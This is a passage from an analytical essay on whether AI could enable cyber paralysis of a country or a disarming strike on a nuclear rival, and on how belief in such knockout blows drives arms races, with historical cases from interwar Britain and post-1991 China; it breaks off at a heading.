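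*Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk, 2017), an earlier statistical study, compared the timing of cyberattacks and violence in Ukraine and in Syria's civil war, and found that the cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting. Hackers on both sides in Ukraine had trouble reacting to events on the battlefield. The result is good evidence about the attacks that happened, but it does not rule out that a far larger attack could affect the fighting.

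### What AI changed by late 2026

AI has sharply increased the number of software flaws that people find. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the year's count passed 100,000 on November 13, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. It credits only 442 of the flaws to Anthropic, so the increase comes mainly from many other people using such tools.

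Attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws. That share has stayed stable, but if it was the same last year, the number of exploited flaws has doubled, from about 670 to 1,363. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher who thought AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. By September that was starting to change. Greig (2026) reports that Google's analysts saw hackers getting better at using AI to study a patch, work out what it fixes and attack machines that lack it. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of the year, a monthly pace about two-thirds higher than in 2025. Its count is much smaller than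 VulnCheck's, presumably because the two use different criteria, but both counts are rising.

Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that one AI model had found. Of the AI-found flaws in Anthropic's public list, VulnCheck counted 217 as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Hendrix and Faler also think that November outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority suggest that the rush to patch is itself breaking things.

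The clearest example of the race is PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On October 21 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had found with help from OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26 attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable on purpose, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

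The defenders had a head start in October because the people who found the flaws reported them. A hostile government could have kept the flaws secret and used them when it chose. Even then, it would mainly have damaged websites, and many power stations and waterworks would have kept running.

### Who gains from AI

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyberspace favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, then asked how AI might change each. He concluded that no single answer covers them all. His arguments concern attacks of every kind, including theft and extortion, and some of them change when the aim is to disable a country:

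| Feature | Usually favors | In a nationwide attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers need only one success | Attackers | They need many successes at once |
| Attackers choose whom to strike | Attackers | They have to strike the vital systems, however well defended |
| Attackers choose when to strike | Attackers | They keep this advantage, if they can stay hidden |
| Defenders share widespread weaknesses | Attackers | One flaw could open many systems |
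| Attackers must get through every layer of defense | Defenders | They must do so in every vital system |
| Defenders share what they discover | Defenders | One discovery could expose the whole operation |
| Defenders can keep backups and manual controls | Defenders | These decide how long the damage lasts |
| Attacks take time to prepare | Defenders | AI could weaken this advantage |

Attackers probably benefit most from weaknesses that many targets share, as NotPetya showed. Of the defenders' advantages, AI most threatens the time that attackers need to prepare. Lohn notes that attackers who can prepare in days instead of months could join a military operation that would once have ended before they were ready. But he adds that one slow stage still slows the whole operation. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 spent 14 of their 19 months learning to operate the control systems.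 A model with knowledge of such equipment might cut that to days, and might have caught the reversed addresses in 2016. The hackers would still have needed a way in, and a way to check how an unfamiliar grid would respond without alerting its owners.

AI also helps defenders. Small waterworks and power companies cannot afford the experts that a big bank employs, so they have the most to gain from expert software. Defenders can run large models on their own machines and scan everything they own, while attackers inside a network must limit their activity to avoid notice. Lohn thinks skilled attackers might still get through, as the best human ones usually do given enough time. Their success depends on whether many flaws remain. If AI helps defenders fix most of them, or write software they can prove secure, even a superhuman attacker will have fewer ways in.

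Maschmeyer wrote in 2021 that AI might give attackers better control over large operations but would also improve detection, so the trade-off would probably remain. The danger may be greatest in the next few years, while AI is exposing flaws faster than small utilities can fix them.

AI could also remove the defense that worked best in Ukraine, where crews could switch to manual control because their equipment was old enough to have it. Lohn warns that as AI takes over more of the work, designers may leave out the controls people would need in an emergency, and people may forget how to use them. A highly automated country might recover more slowly than Ukraine did.

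### One bad day or paralysis

A one-evening blackout in a capital is frightening and can kill people, but the country functions again the next day. The 2015 attack cut power to 230,000 Ukrainians for six hours, a loss of about 1.4 million person-hours of electricity. A month-long blackout of the whole country, with about 43 million people, would have taken away 31 billion person-hours, more than 20,000 times as much, because it would have affected far more people for far longer.

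A brief disruption can still affect the outcome of a conflict if an army is ready to exploit it. Bateman concluded from the war in Ukraine that cyberattacks can be useful in a surprise opening but matter less as a war goes on. This is one reason they make striking first tempting.

Several kinds of evidence would show that cyberattacks could do more than this:

- Hackers carry out an operation that is fast, large and precise at once. Maschmeyer named such a result as evidence against his own theory.
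- An attack disables several industries that use different equipment, instead of many users of one program.
- Outages last for weeks even though crews have backups and manual controls, for example because the attack has destroyed large transformers.
- The attackers get back in within days of each repair and keep doing so, which would mean that they no longer depend on a stock of prepared tools.

The first two would show that attackers could severely disrupt a whole country for a day. Paralysis requires the last two as well, or at least one of them in an extreme form.

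Governments should gather this evidence before a real attack, because a state with such a weapon would hide it. They could build working copies of several utilities' control systems and give one team the best available AI and a few weeks to break in. A second team would defend with equally good AI, and engineers would then try to restore service. The most informative results would be how many systems were still down after a day, a week and a month, and whether the attackers could bring restored systems down again.

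## Disarming a nuclear-armed rival

A cyberattack that blacked out Russia for a month would leave its missile submarines at sea, and a single submarine carries enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. A nuclear power can lose its electricity, its telephones and most of its army and still retaliate. To paralyze such a country, an attacker has to stop nearly all of its nuclear weapons at about the same time.

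A second-strike capability is the ability to survive a nuclear attack and then strike back. Countries get it mainly by hiding or moving their weapons. Missiles in underground silos can launch within minutes, but an enemy knows where the silos are. Submarines stay hidden, though they get their orders more slowly. Russia and China also carry long-range missiles on trucks, which can leave their garrisons in a crisis.

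Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs*, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that the United States is 15 times wealthier than Russia but still cannot impose its will on it. The political scientist James Fearon gives the starker example of North Korea in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7% of the American population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depended on size, strength and skill. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country that cares more can win.

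A country could escape the auction only by disarming its rival or becoming nearly immune to retaliation. Strategists call an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons a counterforce strike, and they debated its prospects long before AI came up. The admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s said of the Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that a surprise attack on Russia would take 2,890 warheads against 799 aimpoints. They warned that the age of mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, was ending. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, they renewed the warning in 2023.

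### What a few survivors do to the odds

Suppose that an attacker has to destroy *n* launchers and has the same chance *p* of destroying each one, and that success against one does not change the odds against another. Then:

chance that no launcher survives = *p*ⁿ

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
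| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

In an ordinary war, destroying 95% of the enemy's launchers would be a triumph. Against a nuclear power it almost guarantees retaliation.

An attacker can improve these odds in two ways. One is surprise, which reduces *n*. In peacetime a country's silos, airfields, submarine ports and truck garrisons are all fixed targets, so the attacker has to search only for the few submarines at sea. If there are five and the attacker has a 95% chance of getting each one, it has a 77% chance of getting all five. If the enemy is on alert, its trucks and other submarines disperse, and *n* rises.

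Missile defense also helps. If each surviving launcher fires one missile, and the defense stops each missile with a chance *d*, then:

chance that no missile gets through = (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)ⁿ

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of a rival's 100 launchers has a 0.6% chance of escaping retaliation. A defense that stops 90% of what is left raises that chance to 61%, while one that stops only half raises it to 8%.

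These figures all assume that each launcher is destroyed or survives independently of the others. Suppose instead that all 100 launchers depend on orders from one command post, and that the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying it. On average five missiles still get launched, but the chance that none is launched rises from 0.6% to 95%. This makes a shared command system a tempting target.

Relying on a strike against the command post is also dangerous. If there is a one-in-five chance that the launch crews have a backup channel the planners missed, the strike's chance of success falls from 95% to 76%, and if it fails, all 100 missiles are launched. A second shot at the command post would do nothing about the hidden channel, whereas two independent shots at each launcher, each with a 95% chance of destroying it, would raise the chance that no launcher survives from 0.6% to 78%. Planners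 do make such mistakes. In 1991 the Americans listed two Iraqi nuclear sites when there were more than twenty.

### Finding submarines

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would be enough to disarm a nuclear-armed rival, and he compares such a lead to the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War. He expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones to slip into the enemy's country and sabotage its weapons. He gives no designs for these systems and no odds that they would work.

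Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the argument in far more detail in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He argues that cost, not physics, has kept a disarming strike out of reach. He assumes AI that does most of the engineering and paperwork, which would make old and expensive ideas affordable, but he does not assume superintelligence.

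Submarines are the hardest part of disarming a nuclear-armed rival. Pruet and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 it has reached the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its nuclear missiles for decades. In this scenario, before the last of them made its first deployment, undersea sensing would already be fifty years ahead of what the submarine's designers could have expected at the end of its life. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and add that nobody yet has a sound way to project how much AI will speed up science.

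A century of research might also run into physical limits. A submarine's metal gives it a magnetic signature, and in 2017 China developed a superconducting detector that could pick up a submarine from 6 kilometers away. But the signal weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector a thousand times more sensitive would reach only ten times as far, and only if background noise did not drown out the signal. That would still be a big advance, because covering the Atlantic and Pacific, about 250 million square kilometers, would take roughly 22,000 detectors with a range of 60 kilometers, compared with 2.2 million with a range of 6.

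The other methods have gaps too. Radar satellites can sometimes see a submarine's wake, mainly when it is moving fast or close to the surface. Lasers from space can reach about 200 meters down, but not through cloud, and neither method works under sea ice. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale concludes that no single technique would be enough. He thinks a country with a sufficient AI lead could combine several of them in two to four years, using satellites to find the submarines and underwater drones to follow them.

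He also cites a 2025 study by Tom Stefanick, who expects technology over the next twenty years to help submarines more than their hunters. Pimpale replies that AI could put one side many years ahead of the other. Both could be right, because Stefanick's conclusion does not rule out a period in which the hunters are ahead.

### Tracking trucks and stopping missiles

Trucks are easier to find than submarines. A constellation of radar satellites could follow trucks across a whole country, even if its owner had no lead in AI. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a system in 2028.

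The defender has cheap countermeasures, though. It can cover patrol roads with metal mesh that blocks radar, add fabric to hide the trucks from cameras, and send out decoys. Pimpale thinks this would take only months. If 100 real launchers drive among 900 decoys, an attacker that has 600 warheads to spare and cannot tell them apart will destroy about 60 of the real launchers and leave 40.

The war against Iran is a partial test. After 38 days of bombing, Iran still had about 75% of its prewar mobile launchers, according to the leaked CIA assessment. Nuclear warheads destroy a much wider area than the bombs used there, and Pimpale's preferred attack would hit the launchers while they were still parked, but the Iranian result is far from 99.9%.

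This is why he calls missile defense the part that makes the scheme viable. The United States has only 44 interceptors able to defend the whole country, each with a 55% chance of a hit. If it fired four at each of 11 warheads, the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63%. One submarine can carry more than 100 warheads. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the price of an interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million. He also proposes putting about 100,000 small interceptors in orbit, for around $20 billion, to hit missiles just after launch.

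The orbital part looks weaker because most interceptors are always over the wrong part of the earth. For this reason, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that takes a middle position in this debate, estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 62 such missiles launched together from one place. Missiles that burn faster need many times more interceptors. If they need five times as many, the same constellation could stop about 12, fewer than the 20 that a single submarine can carry.

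The same problem affects the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an additional weapon with the price of countering it. In Pimpale's example, stopping a $1 million missile now takes a $10 million interceptor, and he imagines AI cutting the interceptor's price to $100,000. But if stopping one more missile from the same place takes another 1,600 orbital interceptors, those interceptors still cost $160 million. Ground-based interceptors don't need to be multiplied this way, but they have to distinguish real warheads from decoys in space.

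His evidence for a tenfold fall in costs is also incomplete. He found that research and administration make up about half to two thirds of spending at two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between 31% and 51% of today's level, a two- to threefold reduction. The rest would have to come from production and purchased parts. He gives one promising example, an instrument that satellites use to orient themselves, which can cost over $100,000 although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. A tenfold reduction is conceivable, but it also depends on cheaper engineering at every supplier.

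### Silencing the command system

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate. Many nuclear powers are prepared to launch their silo missiles on warning, before the enemy's warheads land. Launching on warning takes six steps, from detecting the attack to getting the missiles safely away. This time the product formula favors the attacker, because the defender needs all six steps to finish in time. If each step has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all six do is about 74%.

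A missile from a submarine near the coast could reach any inland target in about ten minutes, but Lieber and Press expected leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand the attack and respond. An attacker could add to the confusion by hacking or jamming the warning systems. Pimpale guesses that killing the leaders would delay the defender's response by another ten minutes or so while authority passed to someone else. Killing them could also leave nobody able to surrender.

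These methods mostly delay retaliation. A ten-minute delay is enough time to destroy a silo, but a submarine that the attacker has not found can wait for hours. British submarines carry written instructions from the prime minister to follow if their government no longer exists. Fearon argues that the effects of cyberattacks on command systems would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

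### A plan that nobody can rehearse

Fearon's main objection is that an attacker could not be confident a disarming strike would work. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right the first time, against an enemy whose real system the attacker has never tested. A national air traffic network is also complicated, but it operates every day and its engineers learn from failures. An AI can simulate any number of nuclear wars, but without real ones to check the simulations against, nobody can tell whether its estimate of a 99% chance of success is better than a human planner's guess. Winter-Levy and Lalwani make the same objection about malware, which nobody can test on the actual target without revealing it.

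The objection is stronger for some parts of the plan than for others. A navy can test its sensors on its own submarines, track a rival's boats for months, and check its records whenever one returns to port, so an attacker might know quite accurately how good it is at finding submarines. But it cannot rehearse destroying every target within minutes while the enemy's command system fails as predicted. Nor can it test the assumptions that all the strikes share, and if one of those is wrong, every launcher could survive.

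Many of the defender's options require no advanced technology:

- Commanders can choose routes and targets by tossing coins, which no AI can predict from outside the room.
- They can cut their most important computers off from other networks and use printed tables of random codes.
- Submarines can hide in large inland lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarines cannot follow.
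- A desperate government can hide small nuclear devices on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's country, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would bypass missile defenses. Pimpale considers it a minor threat because it can reach only coastal targets and sonar lines could detect it. He says less about bombs that are already in place, although he suggests that the attacker could use smuggled bombs.

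Fearon also draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that no possible computer could combine data from many sensors well enough for a perfect strike. This is the less convincing objection, because some problems that are impossible to solve perfectly in general still have good approximate answers in most real cases. But a perfect strike leaves little room for approximation, and the defender can use decoys to make its own case one of the hard cases.

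Fearon concedes that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed against today's forces, but he expects the threatened country to change its forces in response. He makes one large exception, for AI that could control the minds of officers or leaders, and admits that he does not know what anyone could do about that.

### How large and how secret a lead

The two sides disagree mostly about time. Pimpale's argument requires a lead that lasts while factories build the satellites, drones and interceptors, which he expects to take a total of two to five years. Fearon's argument requires the defender to notice and have time to respond. He stresses that physics, engineering, production and training all come between an AI's idea and a working weapon. Aschenbrenner assumes that robot factories would multiply quickly and so avoid the delay. Without that assumption, his claim that a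 lead of months could be enough has little support.

The attacker also has to choose between secrecy and missile defense. An attack works best if the enemy is unprepared, so Pimpale suggests hiding radar functions in ordinary communications satellites. But nobody can hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and he accepts that missile defense fits better with an open build-up, which gives the defender three to five years to add warheads, build tunnels and keep more submarines at sea. An attacker that builds in secret has no defense against the weapons its strike misses. Pimpale hopes that the attacker's better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent the next, but metal mesh and decoys take months while satellites take years.

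Secrecy weakens Fearon's case too. A government that does not know its trucks are visible from space has no reason to cover its roads. His countermeasures reliably protect a country only if it adopts some of them before it has proof that it needs them.

A big lead is also hard to keep. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale points out that today's kind of AI improves over months or years, not hours, so several countries can advance together. He put the American lead over China at about seven months in 2026. If that gap held while the United States spent three years building a missile shield, then seven months into the project China would have AI as good as the AI that started it, with 29 months of construction left. He expects the gap to widen once AI does more of its own development and governments guard AI secrets better.

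*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers an attempt to disarm China unlikely to succeed, because China has its own AI industry and could use it to strengthen its forces. Russia has a huge arsenal but hardly any AI industry, so it could fall far behind. The essay considers this more likely to lead to economic decline and political collapse than to a sudden strike. The smaller nuclear powers have fewer warheads and are easier to disarm. The essay argues that a large lead in AI might make a strike on a major power possible, but that success would never be certain enough to justify the risk.

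Recent evidence on AI research supports part of Pimpale's case. He set his scenario in the mid-2030s, when he expected AI to do most computer programming. By June 2026, Dario Amodei had already reported that AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies. Pimpale also cites a benchmark from the evaluator METR that measures how long a task AI can complete. He wrote in 2026 that models could handle hour-long tasks with 80% accuracy and were improving exponentially. If the trend held, he expected them to manage tasks of several days by the early 2030s.

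If AI doubled the pace of research, a seven-month lead would equal 14 months of progress at the old speed. The lead would still be only seven months for manufacturing and launches, which faster research does not by itself speed up. Faster AI research therefore makes a large gap in designs more likely, but it is not evidence that anyone can build the hardware before a rival reacts. The radar satellites that the United States plans to launch from 2028 should provide better evidence, because they will show how much AI shortens the time from design to a working constellation.

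## How belief in a knockout blow feeds arms races

A government can start preparing for a disarming strike long before it believes one would work. It only has to think the chance of success is too large to ignore, or that its rival thinks so. Weapons of doubtful power have driven arms races this way before.

### Why a skeptic might race

Suppose that a lead in AI has a chance *p* of letting its holder paralyze a rival. Racing raises a country's chance of getting that lead by *g*. Winning is worth *V* and losing costs *L*. Whatever probability racing moves from losing to winning both gains *V* and avoids *L*, so racing pays if:

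*p* × *g* × (*V* + *L*) > cost of racing

A skeptic might put *p* at 5%. If racing raises the chance of being first by 40 percentage points, and *V* and *L* add up to 100, the left side is 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2, so racing is worthwhile at any cost below 2. A government that valued the stakes, *V* + *L*, at one year of American output, roughly $30 trillion, could justify spending up to $600 billion on a race it thought was 95% likely to be pointless.

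The calculation leaves out two things. The rival may respond by racing too, which cancels most of the gain in the chance of being first. And the race itself may cause a disaster, such as a war or an AI that its makers cannot control. If racing adds a chance *r* of a disaster that costs *D*, then racing pays only if:

*p* × *g* × (*V* + *L*) − *r* × *D* > cost of racing

The table keeps *p* at 5% and the stakes at 100, and assumes a disaster that also costs 100.

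| Situation | Gain in the chance of being first | Added chance of disaster | Racing pays at any cost below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival does not respond, race is safe | 40 points | 0 | 2 |
| Rival races too, race is safe | 4 points | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rival does not respond, race is dangerous | 40 points | 1 point | 1 |
| Rival races too, race is dangerous | 4 points | 1 point | Never pays |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much the missing terms matter to a skeptic. For someone who puts *p* at 5%, one added point of disaster risk cancels 20 points of advantage in the race, compared with only two for a believer who puts *p* at 50%. So people who are sure the weapon will work should accept far more danger to get it first, unless they also think a more powerful technology is more dangerous.

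### Britain and the bomber

British officials in the 1920s and 1930s feared a "knockout blow", in which an enemy air force would open the next war by bombing London so heavily that the country collapsed within weeks. Richard Titmuss traced the official forecasts in his government history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), starting with the German raids of the First World War in the chapter *The Expected Attack*.

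Over the whole First World War, German bombs killed or injured about 16 people for each ton dropped on Britain. In sixteen night raids on London, the figure was 52. In 1924 the Air Staff, which ran the Royal Air Force, rounded this to 50 and applied it to future attacks on crowded cities. Titmuss lists the flaws in a footnote to *The Expected Consequences*. The Air Staff counted 21 tons of bombs, while the official air history gave about 24.5. Of the 1,088 casualties, 130 came from British anti-aircraft shells and 28 from a rush into a shelter. With these corrections, the rate is about 38 per ton. The Air Staff also assumed that the rate would stay the same after days of bombing, although many Londoners would have left by then.

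Officials then multiplied the 50 by the weight of bombs they expected, which kept growing:

| Year of estimate | Bombs expected in a day |
|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons |
| 1924 | 100 tons on the first day, falling to 50 |
| 1934 | Up to 150 tons |
| 1937 | 644 tons, with perhaps 3,500 on the first day |
| 1939 | 700 tons on average for two weeks |

By 1937 most senior civil servants no longer knew where the casualty multiplier came from. That year a defense committee assumed that a 60-day attack might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. The Home Office calculated that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month, and considered mass burials in lime instead. The Ministry of Health sent out a million burial forms. A group of eminent psychiatrists warned that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. London's police commissioner wanted 17,000 soldiers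 to prevent panic and control the crowds leaving the city, and the Admiralty feared "a temporary paralysis" of parts of the government.

A better number was available before the war. At the end of 1938 the Home Office raised its estimate to 72 casualties per ton, based on a few days of raids on Barcelona in the Spanish Civil War. About six months later it received figures for nearly all the bombing of that city, which worked out at 17 per ton. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether hospital planners ever saw the later figures.

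The real rate in London and other large cities in 1940 and 1941 was 15 to 20. *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of the same history, reports that the attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war, a tenth of the number forecast for two months. German aircraft dropped less on London in five years than the Air Staff had expected in the first two weeks. In *The expected holocaust* (2008), a post on his blog Airminded, the historian Brett Holman found that the expected blow would have been about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the Blitz. He used the most pessimistic official multiplier, but a forecast half as large would still have been far too high.

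The planners deserve credit for some of the difference, because shelters and evacuation saved lives. But while preparing for deaths, they underestimated homelessness and paid little attention to it. The bombs drove about 35 people out of their homes for every civilian killed.

### What the fear did to British policy

Forecasts of a knockout blow from the air fed the air race of the 1930s. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, then a senior minister and later prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through," and that the only defense was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed Britain's. In March 1935 Hitler told visiting British ministers that his air force had already caught up with theirs. He was exaggerating, but within two months the British government approved a larger expansion of its own. For most of the decade the Air Staff wanted to answer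 bombers with bombers. Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordinating defense, got priority for fighters only at the end of 1937, against the Air Staff's advice.

In September 1938 Hitler demanded the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Londoners dug trenches in the parks, and hundreds of thousands fled the city. Britain and France agreed to his demand at Munich. The National Archives' *Extract from War Cabinet Minutes concerning civil defence, November 1939* puts British spending on air raid precautions at £9.5 million in 1937–38 and about £51 million after the crisis.

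Yet Germany could not have delivered the blow. According to the International Churchill Society (2015), a staff officer of the German Second Air Force noted that his service could inflict only pinpricks on Britain. German bombers were obsolete and based in Germany, far from the Channel. *The Luftwaffe*, a history of the service, points out that German planners also overrated strategic bombing to some extent.

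Historians disagree about how much fear of bombing explains Munich. History Today's *The Spectre of the Bomber* treats it as a key influence on appeasement, the policy of making concessions to Hitler. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat, expected war and wanted to delay it until rearmament had caught up. Others think Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain hoped to prevent the war altogether. The first two explanations are largely compatible, because a government that overrates its enemy's bombers will also overrate the need for delay.

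The delay gave Britain time to build the fighters and radar stations that won the air battle of 1940. It also gave Germany time to arm and to take Czechoslovakia's tanks and arms factories. Holman calls the knockout blow "a myth with consequences" in *The Next War in the Air*. An exaggerated fear can produce good defenses, but it can also persuade a government to give up an ally to avoid an attack the enemy cannot make.

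Ministers reasonably took the forecast seriously, because even a one-in-ten chance that it was right meant an expected loss of 60,000 lives in two months. Their mistake was to leave the multiplier unexamined for fifteen years. A few weeks of work on it could have changed the estimate by more than any argument about strategy.

### What China learned from 1991

Chinese officers watched an American-led coalition destroy an Iraqi army that resembled their own, with Soviet-style weapons and large formations. In early 1993 China's leaders told the armed forces to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions. Three years later the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups toward Taiwan during a crisis, and Beijing could do little about it. China's official military budget grew by more than 10% in most years from then until 2015.

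In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), Herbert Lin, a Stanford University scholar of security and technology, describes how China adopted the kind of weapons that had won the Gulf War and adapted them mainly to keep American forces, especially carriers, far from its coast. China did not have to match the American navy ship for ship if its missiles could make the nearby sea too dangerous for them.

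Chinese military writers also developed a theory called "system destruction warfare." They treat an enemy force as a system of sensors, command posts, weapons and supplies held together by communications. Planners try to cut the flow of information, disable key parts, break the links between them and slow the enemy's cycle of finding and striking targets. They expect the enemy to lose the ability and the will to fight once the system stops working. The Americans had made nearly the same promise for their own air campaign, so China was preparing to survive such an attack and to carry one out.

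The 1991 attack did not paralyze Iraq's government, so a Chinese planner who took paralysis as the lesson of that war was mistaken about what had happened. The war did show that precise weapons and good sensors beat an army without them, and that lesson alone would have justified much of China's military buildup. Taiwan was another reason for the buildup, and a fast-growing economy paid for it.

The Americans responded with their current effort, which Lin calls the third "offset," an attempt to make up for an enemy's greater numbers with technology. The first offset relied on nuclear weapons and the second on stealth and precision. The third relies partly on AI, autonomous weapons and faster decisions, and China is one of its main targets. The Chinese theory of intelligentized war is part of the same back-and-forth. Each side can justify its program as a response to the other's, and each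 is partly right.

### Why such promises find believers

Lin uses the term "fallacy of the last move" for the belief that one new weapon will bring a permanent advantage. His main example is a missile that carries several warheads and can aim each at a different target. When the United States deployed such missiles in the early 1970s, officials expected to stay ahead for a generation. The Soviet Union soon had its own, on larger rockets that could carry more warheads. If a missile carries ten warheads and an attacker aims two at each silo, one missile can destroy up to five silos. Both sides ended up less safe because their land-based missiles had become attractive targets.

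Lin first gives psychological reasons why capable people forget that a rival will respond to a weapon aimed at it. People under pressure want a firm answer and hold on to the first one they find. They plan for the best case and overlook what nobody has shown them, such as the decoys missing from a successful missile defense test. They also demand less proof for claims they like, asking "Can I believe this?", than for claims they dislike, asking "Must I believe this?"

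He adds reasons specific to American military culture. Many Americans remember radar and the atomic bomb as the inventions that won the Second World War, and soldiers learn to persevere whatever the obstacles. That attitude helps troops under fire but is a bad way to judge whether a laser works. James Abrahamson, who ran President Reagan's program for a shield against Soviet missiles in the 1980s, said that "we can do just about anything, technically." The government spent tens of billions of dollars on the program and never deployed a weapon from it.

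People whose budgets depend on the promise also have an interest in defending it. A program manager who admits to serious problems may lose the money to a competing program before he can fix them, and the services compete with each other for the same funds. Contractors have similar interests. A vice president of the arms company BAE Systems said that the rail gun, an electromagnetic cannon, would "revolutionize naval warfare." The Navy canceled it in 2021, partly because the barrels wore out so fast, after spending about $500 million over 15 years.

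Britain's Air Staff also stood to gain from belief in a knockout blow. The Royal Air Force had become a separate service only in 1918 and spent the 1920s defending its independence, which was easier if bombers could decide wars alone. The Air Staff also supplied the forecasts of German bombing, which the Ministry of Health was in no position to dispute. The airmen may have believed every number. Lin allows that program managers may be sincere too, since outsiders can't tell sincere optimism from strategic optimism, and both have the same effect on budgets.

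AI companies are now in a similar position, because they know the technology best and profit from demand for it. As a warning, Lin cites a test of a program for finding missiles in images. Its developers had trained it on single missiles seen at an angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles seen from nearly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time and reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers.

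Lin mostly chose weapons that disappointed, which weakens his evidence. A fair test would take every weapon that officials once called revolutionary and count how many were. He does discuss GPS, which government auditors doubted in 1977 and on which American forces now depend. He concludes that people overrate a technology in the short run and underrate it in the long run. This pattern is a reason to distrust promises about next year's war, but it does little to settle whether AI will be decisive in twenty years. AI has also improved much faster than rail guns did, and developers can fix software without building new hardware.

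### The race in official words

In the strategy that the Department of War adopted in January 2026, Pete Hegseth treated an "AI arms race" as an established fact. He set deadlines and gave officers a reason to agree with him, because budget officials will review the funding of any exercise or experiment that makes no meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems. Use of a system will also help decide its future funding. Hegseth asked for measures of AI's effect on missions, which could identify tools that do not help. But use is much easier to count than effect, and a commander who leaves AI out of an exercise for good reasons now risks losing funding.

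Hegseth repeated the message in public, speaking of pushing "all of our chips in" on AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. President Trump made a similar point in September: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

That quotation appears in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who think the race is partly an American invention. They see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that American actors had constructed almost the entire story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Washington has also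 acted inconsistently with that story by allowing the sale of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Rendall and colleagues have a stronger case about superintelligence than about military AI in general. Chinese military authors write openly about AI-driven war, and China's army is clearly trying to adopt the technology. China could compete hard over drones and targeting software without running a secret project to build superintelligence. It could also be hiding such a project, which the public behavior that Rendall and colleagues rely on might not reveal. They concede that China may start to race if it believes the Americans are racing, and Hegseth's memo gives it reason to think so.

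### The case for racing

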